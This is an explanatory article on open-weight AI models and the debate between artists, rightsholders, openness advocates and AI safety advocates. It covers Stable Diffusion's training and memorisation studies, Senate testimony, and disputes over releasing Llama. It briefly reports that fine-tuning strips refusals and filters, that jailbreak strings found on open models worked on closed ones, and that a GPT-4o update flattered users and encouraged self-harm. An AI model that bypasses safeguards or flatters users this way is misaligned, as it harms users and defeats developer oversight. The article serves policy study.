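# Open-weight AI models and the split between creator advocates and AI safety advocates

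## What releasing a model's weights changes, and who the parties are

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. Someone who has them can run the model on their own computer, alter it and share it without asking the developer. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out as an open-weight model in August 2022, and developers have since released others that generate text, images, code and video.

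Two groups with little else in common object to the release of model weights. Many artists, performers and rightsholders object because the models learned from their work without consent and can imitate it on any machine that can run them. Some AI safety advocates object because a capable model can help an attacker and cannot be withdrawn once released. Some companies, nonprofits, scholars and artists think that release does more good than harm. How much the two objections overlap depends on what a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

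### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the strengths of its internal connections, and training sets them by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) describes the process for language models. The model sees a stretch of text, predicts the next fragment, and adjusts its weights when the prediction is wrong. Most image generators learn a different task, which *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description.

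*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) puts the training set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 600 million images and estimates that about a third of them, more than 191 million, contain artwork. The finished model stores patterns drawn from these images rather than the image files, though it can sometimes reproduce a work closely. The California staff saw no practical way to remove a particular work from the model.

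People can use a closed model only through its developer's website, app or programming interface, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, ranks models by how much access outsiders have. The scale starts with models no outsider can use, followed by those available through apps and programming interfaces, and then "open-weight" models, whose weights the public can download.

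"Open-source AI" is a stricter label than "open-weight", though people often use it for any downloadable model. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most released models don't meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without training code. The definition doesn't require consent from the people whose work is used for training, so a model trained on scraped paintings could qualify if its developer described the scraping in full.

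Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can produce a small add-on file called an adapter, usually by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one layer of a model is a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, *W*. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all one million weights. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and learns two thin grids, for example *B* (1,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 1,000), so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. The adapter then contains 8 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 16,000 numbers for that layer, under 2% of the original.

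This makes adapters easy to train and share. Training one takes only a few images and modest computing power, according to *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026). *Customization under Fire* (2026) examines adapters in circulation, including one that imitates the fantasy illustrator Clyde Caldwell and another that imitates the digital artist Artem Chebokha. Other adapters copy real people. Qiu and colleagues cite a study of 221,304 files on Civitai, a site for sharing models, in which 33,804 (15.27%) were flagged as targeting real individuals.

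An adapter works only when attached to base weights. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models, but the customised model stays on the developer's servers and is subject to the developer's rules.

### What a developer gives up

An illustrator whose style others like to copy has a stake in the release of a model's weights, and so does an engineer who defends a hospital's computers and worries about attackers using AI.

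A company that keeps its weights can refuse requests by screening what users type and what the model returns. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (Creative Commons, 2026) gives the example of a filter that blocks pictures resembling famous Star Wars characters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who downloads a model can leave such filters off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning removes those too. According to the same paper, enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make the work harder. As a result, nobody can block the illustrator's name as a prompt on every copy, and the engineer has to assume that a model that declines to write attack code will write it after some retraining.

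Knowledge that the developer left out of the training data is harder to restore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that such filtering prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering may help the engineer less than that figure suggests, because knowledge of how to attack a network overlaps with knowledge of how to defend one. Casper and colleagues treat that overlap as an open problem.

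The developer also can no longer tell who uses the model. A closed service has accounts and logs, so its developer can check customers' identities, notice a suspicious pattern and cut someone off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that after release, developers cannot observe use or trace an incident to its source, and users can remove any built-in marks that label output as AI-made. For the engineer, that removes an early warning and a lead for investigators. The illustrator loses the records that would show who made the imitations and how many. Searching the sharing sites is a poor substitute, since moderators there still rely heavily on the uploader's own description, and an uploader can leave out the artist's name. Even closed developers have only what Tse and colleagues call "narrow" knowledge of what customers finally do with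 a model.

Releasing a model's weights also means that its developer can no longer fully withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, for which no such reversal is possible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not someone who saved the file. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. If the illustrator wins a promise that the next version will omit the disputed pictures, the old version will still work. Attackers will already have the model if the engineer's colleagues discover after release that it is unusually good at breaking into hospital systems.

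Charging for use is the control that safety advocates discuss least and creators have most reason to care about. A closed service earns money each time someone uses it, and could share that money with creators. Bria, an Israeli company that trains on licensed images, has a scheme for doing so. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), it measures how much each licensor's images contributed to a generated picture and pays the licensor accordingly. The calculation needs a record of what the model generated, and a copy running offline presumably sends none. Bria requires people to fill in a form before they download its weights and forbids commercial use, so it can still charge commercial users who follow its terms.

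The engineer considers a price a minor obstacle to attackers, though a payment leaves a trail. An attacker who downloads the weights pays only for hardware, which can still be expensive. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Both people may also want to be able to download the weights. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to incidents, without depending on a few suppliers. The illustrator can train an adapter on private sketches without sending them to a company. Tse and colleagues add that some safety research needs direct access to the weights, which an ordinary programming interface does not give.

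### Consent and harm

Arguments about release often conflate whether the developer had permission to use the training material with whether the released model can do serious harm. The answers are independent. A model trained entirely on licensed security manuals might be very good at hacking into hospital systems. Training a model on watercolours scraped without permission does not give it that ability.

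Sorting image generators by openness and by permission gives four combinations.

| | Trained without permission | Trained with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Stable Diffusion: satisfies neither group | FIBO: satisfies creator advocates in part |
| Closed | Midjourney v7: satisfies safety advocates on release, creator advocates hardly at all | Firefly: comes closest to satisfying both |

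The left-hand column is based on how the companies gathered pictures. According to Creative Bloq, the developers of both Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used billions of pictures scraped from the web for training and did not ask the artists first. Whether that was unlawful is disputed. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros sued Midjourney in 2025, and the company's defence is fair use, the exception in US copyright law for some unlicensed copying. The case was still open in July 2026, according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026).

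Midjourney keeps all the controls described above, so safety advocates have no complaint about release. Creator advocates also benefit slightly, because there is one company to sue and it could filter its output if it lost. Stable Diffusion was trained without creators' consent, and releasing its weights removed those controls.

Adobe trains Firefly on licensed pictures, such as those in Adobe Stock, and on works whose copyright has expired, and it places safeguards on prompts and output. Adobe (2026) holds that its existing contributor terms allowed the training, but some contributors question whether they gave permission. Adobe pays them a discretionary yearly bonus and offers no opt-out for stock content. In TechRadar's *Creators slam Adobe over Firefly AI training*, critics want notice when Adobe uses a picture and a way to refuse, but nobody alleges that the practice is illegal.

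FIBO is Bria's downloadable image model. Bria trained it on 479 million licensed images, with no scraping, and excluded public figures and copyrighted fictional characters. Two components came from elsewhere. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, trained one of them, the part that reads the prompt, on 11.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of web and other data, and Bria makes no claim about where that data came from. Bria also calls FIBO open source, but the model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition because commercial use is banned, so "open-weight" is the accurate term. The European Open Source AI Index found no public data sources for an earlier Bria model, whose weights, like FIBO's, are available only after signing up.

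Consent at the training stage, as with FIBO, also gives illustrators only limited protection. Ren and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned almost exclusively from photographs could still imitate artists. They filtered a collection down to about 9 million images (a hand check of 10,000 still found about 70 with artwork in them), trained an image generator on it from scratch, and then made adapters for 17 artists from 9 to 50 paintings each. When participants compared the results with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% thought the photograph-trained model matched the style better. A different imitation technique running on Stable Diffusion beat it, so art in the training data still helps, but it isn't necessary. Once a competent image model is downloadable, people can imitate an artist by making an adapter from a few dozen paintings, even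 if the original training set was fully licensed. FIBO's approach might therefore satisfy an illustrator who wants payment for training, but not one who wants the imitations to stop.

For safety advocates, a model's risk depends partly on whether it is open, but not on whether creators permitted the use of their work. The engineer has little to fear from any of the four models. Image generators do enable a different kind of grave harm, and Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight ones have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The fear of catastrophe concerns language models with skills in hacking or biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it found the model only 1.2 percentage points behind its leading closed model on a test of practical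 knowledge relevant to biological risk. That result would have been the same if all the training data had been licensed.

### The four parties

Creator advocates are artists, performers and authors, their unions, and the trade bodies of rightsholders who campaign on AI. They disagree about what they want. *Mapping Risks, Actors, and Interventions in an Open Source Environment* describes a roundtable where some participants put control and consent ahead of payment, some doubted that any payment scheme could work, and some argued that fixing the training data would not prevent the loss of work. It is also unclear who speaks for artists. The California staff cite a 2025 study by the Mozilla Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, with 91 participants in Los Angeles, in which over 63% of the creatives felt that no institution represented them. The group was small and from one city, but the finding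 is a reason not to treat a studio's or a union's position as the view of working artists.

AI safety advocates campaign to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through misuse or through loss of human control. They largely agree that release is irreversible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly includes pre-release testing for worst-case misuse among its priorities. They disagree about what should follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, with release where it is safe and delay where it is not. Others ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. Some work directly with developers: Tse and colleagues' framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of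 risks, for lack of substantial evidence that release makes it worse. Someone who mainly fears loss of control may therefore object to closed companies as much as to those that release weights.

Openness advocates are the companies, nonprofits and researchers who defend public release. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) make the academic case that the benefits outweigh the risks, though they count the inability to recall a released model as a real drawback. They would punish improper use but hold developers liable for it only if they built the model to encourage misuse. Openness advocates disagree about training data. Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI endorsed the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, while Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* expected objections from firms that publish weights but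 not their data. Advocates who want training data disclosed are allies for an illustrator trying to find out whether a model used a particular picture.

Academic ethicists, such as those at Abeba Birhane's AI Accountability Lab in Ireland, study the harms AI does now, including exploitation, bias and the concentration of power. Mozilla funded the lab's work on training-data transparency, meaning disclosure of what a model learned from, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. The project looked for the public summaries of training content that EU law requires. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* records that it found 80 summaries, and none for another 46 models. Rightsholders can use such findings. These scholars have reasons to disagree with one another about releasing weights, because open weights let outsiders check a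 model for bias and weaken a few companies' control of the technology, but also let anyone keep exploiting work that its makers never agreed to give.

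## 2022 to 2023: Stable Diffusion and the first objections

In August 2022 the startup Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, first to researchers and then to everyone. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work. By 18 August just over a thousand researchers had the code, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the coming public release was already controversial. Stable Diffusion lacked the filters against toxic content and pictures of public figures that OpenAI's rival system DALL-E 2 had.

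The public release followed on 22 August. A week later the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the one crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the weights and make pictures at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections. A licence allowed commercial use but made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a safety classifier, on by default, removed unwanted pictures. Users could adjust the classifier or, since they had the code, remove it.

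### From captions to an artist's name

Stable Diffusion was trained on images listed in LAION-5B, a dataset from the European nonprofit LAION that pairs 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, said in his Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), that the model was trained on a filtered subset of two billion pairs. The last rounds of training used about 600 million of the more attractive images. According to Stability AI, a second AI model scored how "beautiful" each image was, guided by ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers. This selection may help explain why so many of the 600 million contain artwork.

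LAION published its list, so artists could search it. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films such as *Black Panther*, searched it and said in written testimony to the Senate that LAION's data included almost all of her fine art (Ortiz, 2023, *AI and Copyright*).

The model learns an artist's name as a by-product of learning to remove noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure. Suppose the training program picks a picture *x* with the caption "dragon over a harbour, by Greg Rutkowski". It mixes the picture with random noise *ε*:

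*x′* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

The picture is clean when *a* is 1 and pure noise when *a* is 0. A separate language component turns the caption into numbers. The model takes those numbers, the noisy picture *x′* and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the prediction and the true *ε*.

In a very noisy picture, the caption is one of the few clues to the image underneath. If the pictures captioned with Rutkowski's name share a palette and a way of painting light, weights that connect the name to those features produce better predictions, so training strengthens the connection. When a prompt includes the name, each step of noise removal moves the new picture towards the usual look of pictures captioned with that name. In written answers to the Senate, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz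 (2023) said that her own name works in a prompt only because the model learned partly from her work.

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how many pictures a model needs in its training data to imitate an artist's style. The researchers listed 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, estimated how many images of each the training data held, and had Stable Diffusion make 1,000 pictures in each style. They then looked for the image count at which resemblance to the originals rose sharply. For versions 1.1 and 1.5, it was 112 images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. An art expert's judgments of 20 of the styles closely matched these thresholds. The researchers compared different artists because retraining the model with more or fewer pictures by one artist would cost too much, so their method assumes that one artist's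 pictures affect the model about as much as another's. Images are also harder to count when an artist is listed under more than one name. The model seemed to imitate Gustav Adolf Mossa from only 19 images, until the researchers found 15,850 more under "Mossa".

By this estimate, an illustrator with 50 pictures in the training data is fairly safe from imitation by users who put the illustrator's name in a prompt, but only until someone trains an adapter on those pictures.

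Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist, had no such protection. Users had put his name in prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022, according to a count Ortiz gives for Midjourney, Stability AI and a pornography generator called Unstable Diffusion. Yoon's *Open-Source AI-Generated Art Raises Concerns Amongst Artists* recounts that he first took the attention for good publicity, but changed his mind when web searches showed his name attached to work that wasn't his. Yoon also found people who doubted that artists could ever opt out now that the code was public, comparing it to "putting toothpaste back in the tube".

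### Eshoo's letter and the reply

In September 2022, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, called the release of Stable Diffusion unsafe in a letter to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office. She urged them to use any powers they had against this and similar releases, including export controls, which restrict what technology may go abroad. She compared AI models to nuclear materials because both can serve good or terrible ends. Vote Smart, which archives politicians' statements, has the text of the letter.

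Eshoo's evidence came from the first weeks of use. Chat room users had posted generated photographs of violently beaten Asian women, and 4chan users were sharing generated pornography, some of it of real people. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had told users who wanted offensive images to make them on their own hardware after the release. Eshoo had no case of child abuse images to cite, but she thought it "plausible and probable" that people had made some. She added that nobody could know how much illegal material existed because the model was open. Later misuse of modified open-weight generators confirmed this concern.

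Eshoo's letter listed "images that potentially violate corporate copyright" alongside propaganda, violence, pornography and disinformation as things that DALL-E 2 blocked and Stable Diffusion could produce. She thus raised both safety and copyright complaints about open weights within weeks of the release, and traced both to filters that users could remove. Her copyright complaint concerned only the pictures people make with the model and the rights of companies. She did not mention LAION or the artists whose work had gone into training. Stability AI could have addressed most of her letter by keeping the weights private and copying DALL-E 2's filters, but this would not have addressed the artists' complaint about consent.

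Export controls were also poorly suited to Stable Diffusion, because one of its two lead developers worked in Munich and people had already been downloading the model for a month. Eshoo was probably thinking of later models. On 18 October she sent the same offices a second letter, about AI and biosecurity, which according to DataGuidance cited Stable Diffusion as an example of release without proper safeguards.

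*The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 10 October, argued against the first letter. Ryan Khurana, who wrote it, was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the question. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish the person who misuses it unless its maker intended the harm. He added that nobody restricts Photoshop because some people make grotesque pictures with it, and that the First Amendment protects a good deal of offensive expression. Khurana also saw large benefits in open models. Developers had built many new products on Stable Diffusion in under two months, and he argued that with cheap, widely shared models, the firms with the most computing power would no longer control the field. He said the same technology could help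 detect illicit pictures, including ones drawn from copyrighted work.

This approach is hard to enforce because the authorities can punish misuse only after finding the person responsible, and someone who generates pictures offline leaves no record with the developer. Khurana, like Eshoo, treated copyright as a question about output, and neither asked whether the artists had agreed to anything.

### How often the model copies

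In December 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University published *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the first careful study of whether Stable Diffusion reproduces its training images. They used version 1.4 to generate an image from each of 9,000 random captions in a LAION subset of 12 million images, then used copy-detection software to find the closest match in that subset. About 170 of the generated images (1.88%) scored above 0.5 for similarity, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group.

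The study counted as a copy any object, in the foreground or background, that appeared identically in a training image apart from minor changes. Prompts with the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print", for example, produced one particular sofa about a fifth of the time. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption had served as the prompt. In a separate trial covering around 20 artists, prompts that gave a painting's title and its artist often produced recognisable versions of known paintings, and the style carried over even when the content did not. The researchers didn't measure similarity of style, which they considered too subjective and not usually an infringement.

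The 1.88% figure has errors in both directions. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it missed copies of anything outside the 12 million images searched, such as the version of *The Scream* that the model also produced. Somepalli and colleagues therefore called their result an underestimate. It is one for prompts like theirs, but they used real training captions as prompts, and some of these contain phrases tied to a memorised image. They acknowledged that this may have raised the rate, and *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) makes the same point. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary users' pictures that are copies. Ortiz nevertheless gave the Senate an artist's "napkin math" that used it that way: 25 million downloads of the portrait app Lensa, times 50 pictures each, times 1.88%, gives 23.5 million near-copies. The artist warned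 that Lensa's focus on portraits might skew the result. Ortiz told senators that the study had searched only a small part of the data, though her footnote gives .06% instead of 0.6%.

Nasr and colleagues later applied a stricter test, counting only near-identical reproductions of entire images, and found fewer copies. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each, and found 94 images that the model had reproduced almost exactly. Checking by eye raised the total to 109, or roughly one caption in 3,200. The two results are compatible because the earlier study also counted pictures that copied only part of a training image, such as a sofa. Duplication mattered in both studies. In the earlier one, training images with very close matches appeared about 34 times each in the data, compared with about 12 times for a random image.

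Closed models were no better in this respect. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract 1,000 of the most duplicated training images from Google's unreleased Imagen and recovered 23. Because they chose the most duplicated images, this rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's. In a second trial, with unusual images, they extracted 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that Midjourney version 6 appears to have memorised.

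The similarity scores used in all of this work come without an error rate. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) address this weakness in the newest audit, *The Null Is the Hard Part*. They started from 61 images that other researchers had already caught Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproducing. They compared the scores with those of control images that the model had not memorised, and set the test so that on average no more than 5% of the images it flagged would be false alarms. The test confirmed 36 of the 61 as typically reproduced. Only 2.1% of the generated pictures were pixel-level copies, and the others mostly repeated a layout. *MMDT* (2025) likewise finds that image generators memorise concepts more strongly than pixels. It also reports more memorisation in later Stable Diffusion versions than in earlier ones, with version 2 the worst.

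Near-exact copying is a smaller problem for working illustrators than imitation of style. About 58% of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted were photographs of people, and most of the others were product pictures, logos and posters. Imitation of style is much more common and harder to address under copyright law. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that it increases as prompts get more complex, and experienced users often write complex prompts.

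### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 12 July 2023 Brooks and Ortiz testified before the Senate subcommittee on intellectual property. Brooks argued that open models allow outsiders to look for risks and bias, banks to audit and adapt a model without handing customers' data to a supplier, and small firms to build products without spending millions on training. He also argued that open models make AI more useful to people outside Silicon Valley, and quoted architects and designers who used Stable Diffusion for sketches and mood boards. One of them preferred open models because communities of users could correct the biases of closed companies.

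Brooks argued that training is fair use because a model learns facts, ideas and visual structures that nobody owns. He said the training data "is not stored in the model". Stability AI had been less careful a year earlier, when it announced a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Research on copying supports Brooks's claim for most pictures, though it contradicts him for some. He partly conceded this when he described "overfitting", in which a model overrepresents a particular training image, as a defect that cleaner data would reduce. Ortiz pointed out that Stability AI had itself cited the danger of overfitting when it launched a music model in September 2022. The company said that releasing a model trained on copyrighted data could lead to legal problems, but it took no precaution against this with pictures.

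Brooks offered artists an opt-out. Stability AI had received more than 160 million opt-out requests and promised to honour them when it trained new versions, but this would not change the weights that people already had. The senators spent much of the hearing on opt-outs, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee’s AI Hearing*.

Brooks was franker about misuse in a later submission, *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He acknowledged that open models "pose unique challenges" in this area, and reported over 100 million downloads of the company's models. He described four layers of defence: safer training, filters on hosted services, laws against misuse, and detection tools. He asked lawmakers to weigh the incremental risk of catastrophic misuse against the benefits of access, an early version of the marginal-risk argument.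 Filters on hosted services don't reach downloaded copies, so for those his case rests on the other three layers.

Ortiz complained that companies had taken artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation". She wanted an opt-in system, in which a developer may use a work only after its owner agrees. She argued that an opt-out system makes every artist police billions of data points across a growing number of models, and fails those who never learn that a company has their pictures. She asked Congress to confirm that copyright requires a human author, to let agencies regulate training data and require its disclosure, and to give people whose data companies used without consent a right to sue for damages fixed by law. By then she was a plaintiff in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt.

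None of Ortiz's requests targeted open weights. She made the same criticism of Midjourney and OpenAI, both closed, as of Stability AI, and the two side-by-side comparisons in her testimony, one with the photograph "Afghan Girl" and one with a Quentin Blake illustration, both show output from Midjourney. She faulted Adobe's Firefly for giving stock contributors no chance to refuse and for not fully disclosing its training data. She wanted more openness about training data, and complained in her written answers that AI companies had routinely disclosed their datasets until 2022 and had then become secretive. Artists could show what Stable Diffusion had been trained on because LAION's list was public, but she said it was hard to tell what OpenAI had used.

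### Destroying a model

In her testimony, Ortiz also mentioned a remedy that she did not request. Explaining why opt-outs fail, she wrote that making a large model forget particular works is close to impossible unless the company destroys the model and its training set and starts again. She added in a footnote that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had already imposed this remedy in cases such as one against the photo app company Everalbum. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, and it requires a company that obtained data improperly to give up both the data and what it built with the data.

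A deletion order could work almost completely against a closed model. If a regulator ordered Midjourney to delete a model, the company would erase the weights from its servers. Users could no longer make pictures with that model, though they would still have any they had saved.

The same order against Stability AI would bind only that company. The company could delete its own files, shut its hosted service, and stop building new versions on the old weights, but it could not delete version 1.4 from other people's computers. The release licence let users pass the model on, so the company has no list of who holds it, and Brooks told the Senate that the developer of an open model may have no relationship with those who adapt it. A court would need separate authority over each holder. It could more realistically act against sites that host the files, and Ortiz argued that a company can infringe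 by distributing a model as well as by training one.

Models derived from the original would also survive its deletion, along with some of the images it had memorised. Majhi and Bagchi ran their audit on version 1.5, which continued the training of 1.4, and on RealisticVision 5.1, which members of the public had made by fine-tuning 1.5. The fine-tuned model reproduced 30 of the 61 test images, including 29 of the 36 confirmed for version 1.4. The test is small and covers only three related models, but the overlap is consistent with copied images passing down with the weights.

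People who build on someone else's weights cannot redo the original training, so *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes steering the model away from memorised pictures while it is generating. A company can apply such a method to every request on its own service, but someone who has downloaded the model and wants a memorised picture has no reason to install it.

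## 2023 to 2024: Safety advocates divide over open language models

In early 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone leaked the weights, making them available to anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) recounts that two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive to object to how the company had released the model. In July Meta let anyone download the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial use.

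On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop publishing its AI models' weights. Their announcement, published by insideHPC as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), called the practice "irreversible proliferation". Holly Elmore, who organised the protest, argued that once the weights are public, anyone with an internet connection can modify the models and nobody can recall them, even if they turn out to be unsafe. She said that Meta planned to keep publishing weights, and that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had said he was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, even AI with superhuman abilities. She called this "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI". She argued that governments should regulate AI as they regulate drugs and aircraft, so that a model is safe before its developer releases it.

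Few people disputed that release is permanent. But the argument also assumes that Meta would sooner or later release a model dangerous enough to regret, and the safety community split over that assumption. In online discussion before the protest, some people who feared advanced AI as much as Elmore did objected that Meta's existing models were nowhere near that dangerous. One critic expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm. He worried that if campaigners called them unsafe, people would remember the false alarm in five or ten years, when the danger might be real. He wanted the protest to target Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what later models might do.

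Others replied that the models already did harm and that a protest had to be simple. In the announcement, Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, pointed to non-consensual pornography and graphic violence made with released models, and predicted that Llama 2 and its successors would help with fraud and propaganda. One participant in the discussion saw an advantage in campaigning on both current and future harms. If the law required advanced models to pass a list of tests before release, the participant argued, the list could include respect for intellectual property, and campaigners worried about human extinction would gain allies. Safety groups and performers tried a similar alliance in 2024.

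The organisers dropped one complaint, that Meta was falsely calling Llama open source, after critics pointed out that it was inconsistent to want less openness and also fault Meta for not being open enough.

### The case for restricting release

The same autumn, a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the fullest statement of the safety case, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI, but argued that this would not hold for some models likely to appear soon. They defined extreme harm as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and cited a proposed threshold of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

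Their argument begins with the fact that users can train away a released model's refusals. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains that this is fairly easy because safety training mostly changes how readily a model uses an ability and leaves the ability in place. Llama 2 users didn't even need to remove the refusals, because Meta also published a base version without safety training.

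Released weights can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of open models to find strings of text that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Defenders of openness often cite open-source software, where publishing code improves security because more people can find flaws and everyone can install the fixes. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to highly capable models. Finding a flaw in a model takes a lot of time and money, the fix is often unclear, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has reason to keep the old version. The greatest danger may not come from a flaw at all, since a model that works as intended can help an attacker.

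The permanence of a release matters more when many people build on the model. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted 12,132 variants of Meta's Llama models, published by 4,560 outside developers and downloaded more than 11 million times by February 2024. Stability AI offered the figures as evidence of innovation, but they also show how many copies would stay in use if Meta changed its mind about releasing the models.

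The last and least certain part of the case was that models keep improving. Seger and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They relied partly on Anthropic, which had tested its own model with biosecurity experts and judged the effects "likely small today" but possibly serious within two to three years. Anthropic had unusual access to the evidence, but it also had a commercial interest in the question because it sells closed models. Seger's group advised developers to assume that the next generation could be dangerous, and to consider staged release or supervised access for researchers before publishing weights. It did not ask for a general ban like the one the protesters wanted from Meta, and it expected that some withheld models could become safe to release once society had better defences.

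### Safety researchers who want the weights

Other safety researchers thought restrictions would damage their own field. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes language models, told the US government in 2024 that restricting open weights would have serious drawbacks and little benefit. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI argued that open models let people study a model's internal behaviour while in use, and check its training process and data for signs that it is unsafe for a particular job.

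A researcher with a model's weights can record what each internal component does as the model reads a sentence, switch a component off, and see whether the answer changes, while someone who can only send questions to a closed model sees only its answers. One team that Kapoor and colleagues cite used this kind of access to work out how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, identifies who receives something in a sentence. Kapoor and colleagues also list studies of watermarks, ways to verify what a model was trained on, and ways to stop it from leaking sensitive information. Two of the EleutherAI researchers, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, are among the paper's 25 authors.

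The same list includes research showing that a little further training can undo a model's safety training and that attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Much of the evidence for restricting weights therefore came from people who had access to them. This supports giving researchers access, but it also means that publishing the weights helped someone find the attacks.

Seger and colleagues wanted researchers and auditors to have supervised access instead. That would answer part of the objection, but a company would still decide who gets access and for how long. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents others from repeating experiments, and that built-in filters can make some research impossible. One study they cite simulated how people behave online, including how they abuse others, so it needed an unfiltered model.

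GPT-2 was far behind the best models by 2023, so research of that kind doesn't show that the most capable models need to be published. The argument for release is stronger for dangers that appear only in advanced systems, because researchers can't study those in an old model. But safety advocates least want those systems released. Giving the files only to vetted researchers isn't an easy compromise either, because the files can leak, as LLaMA's did.

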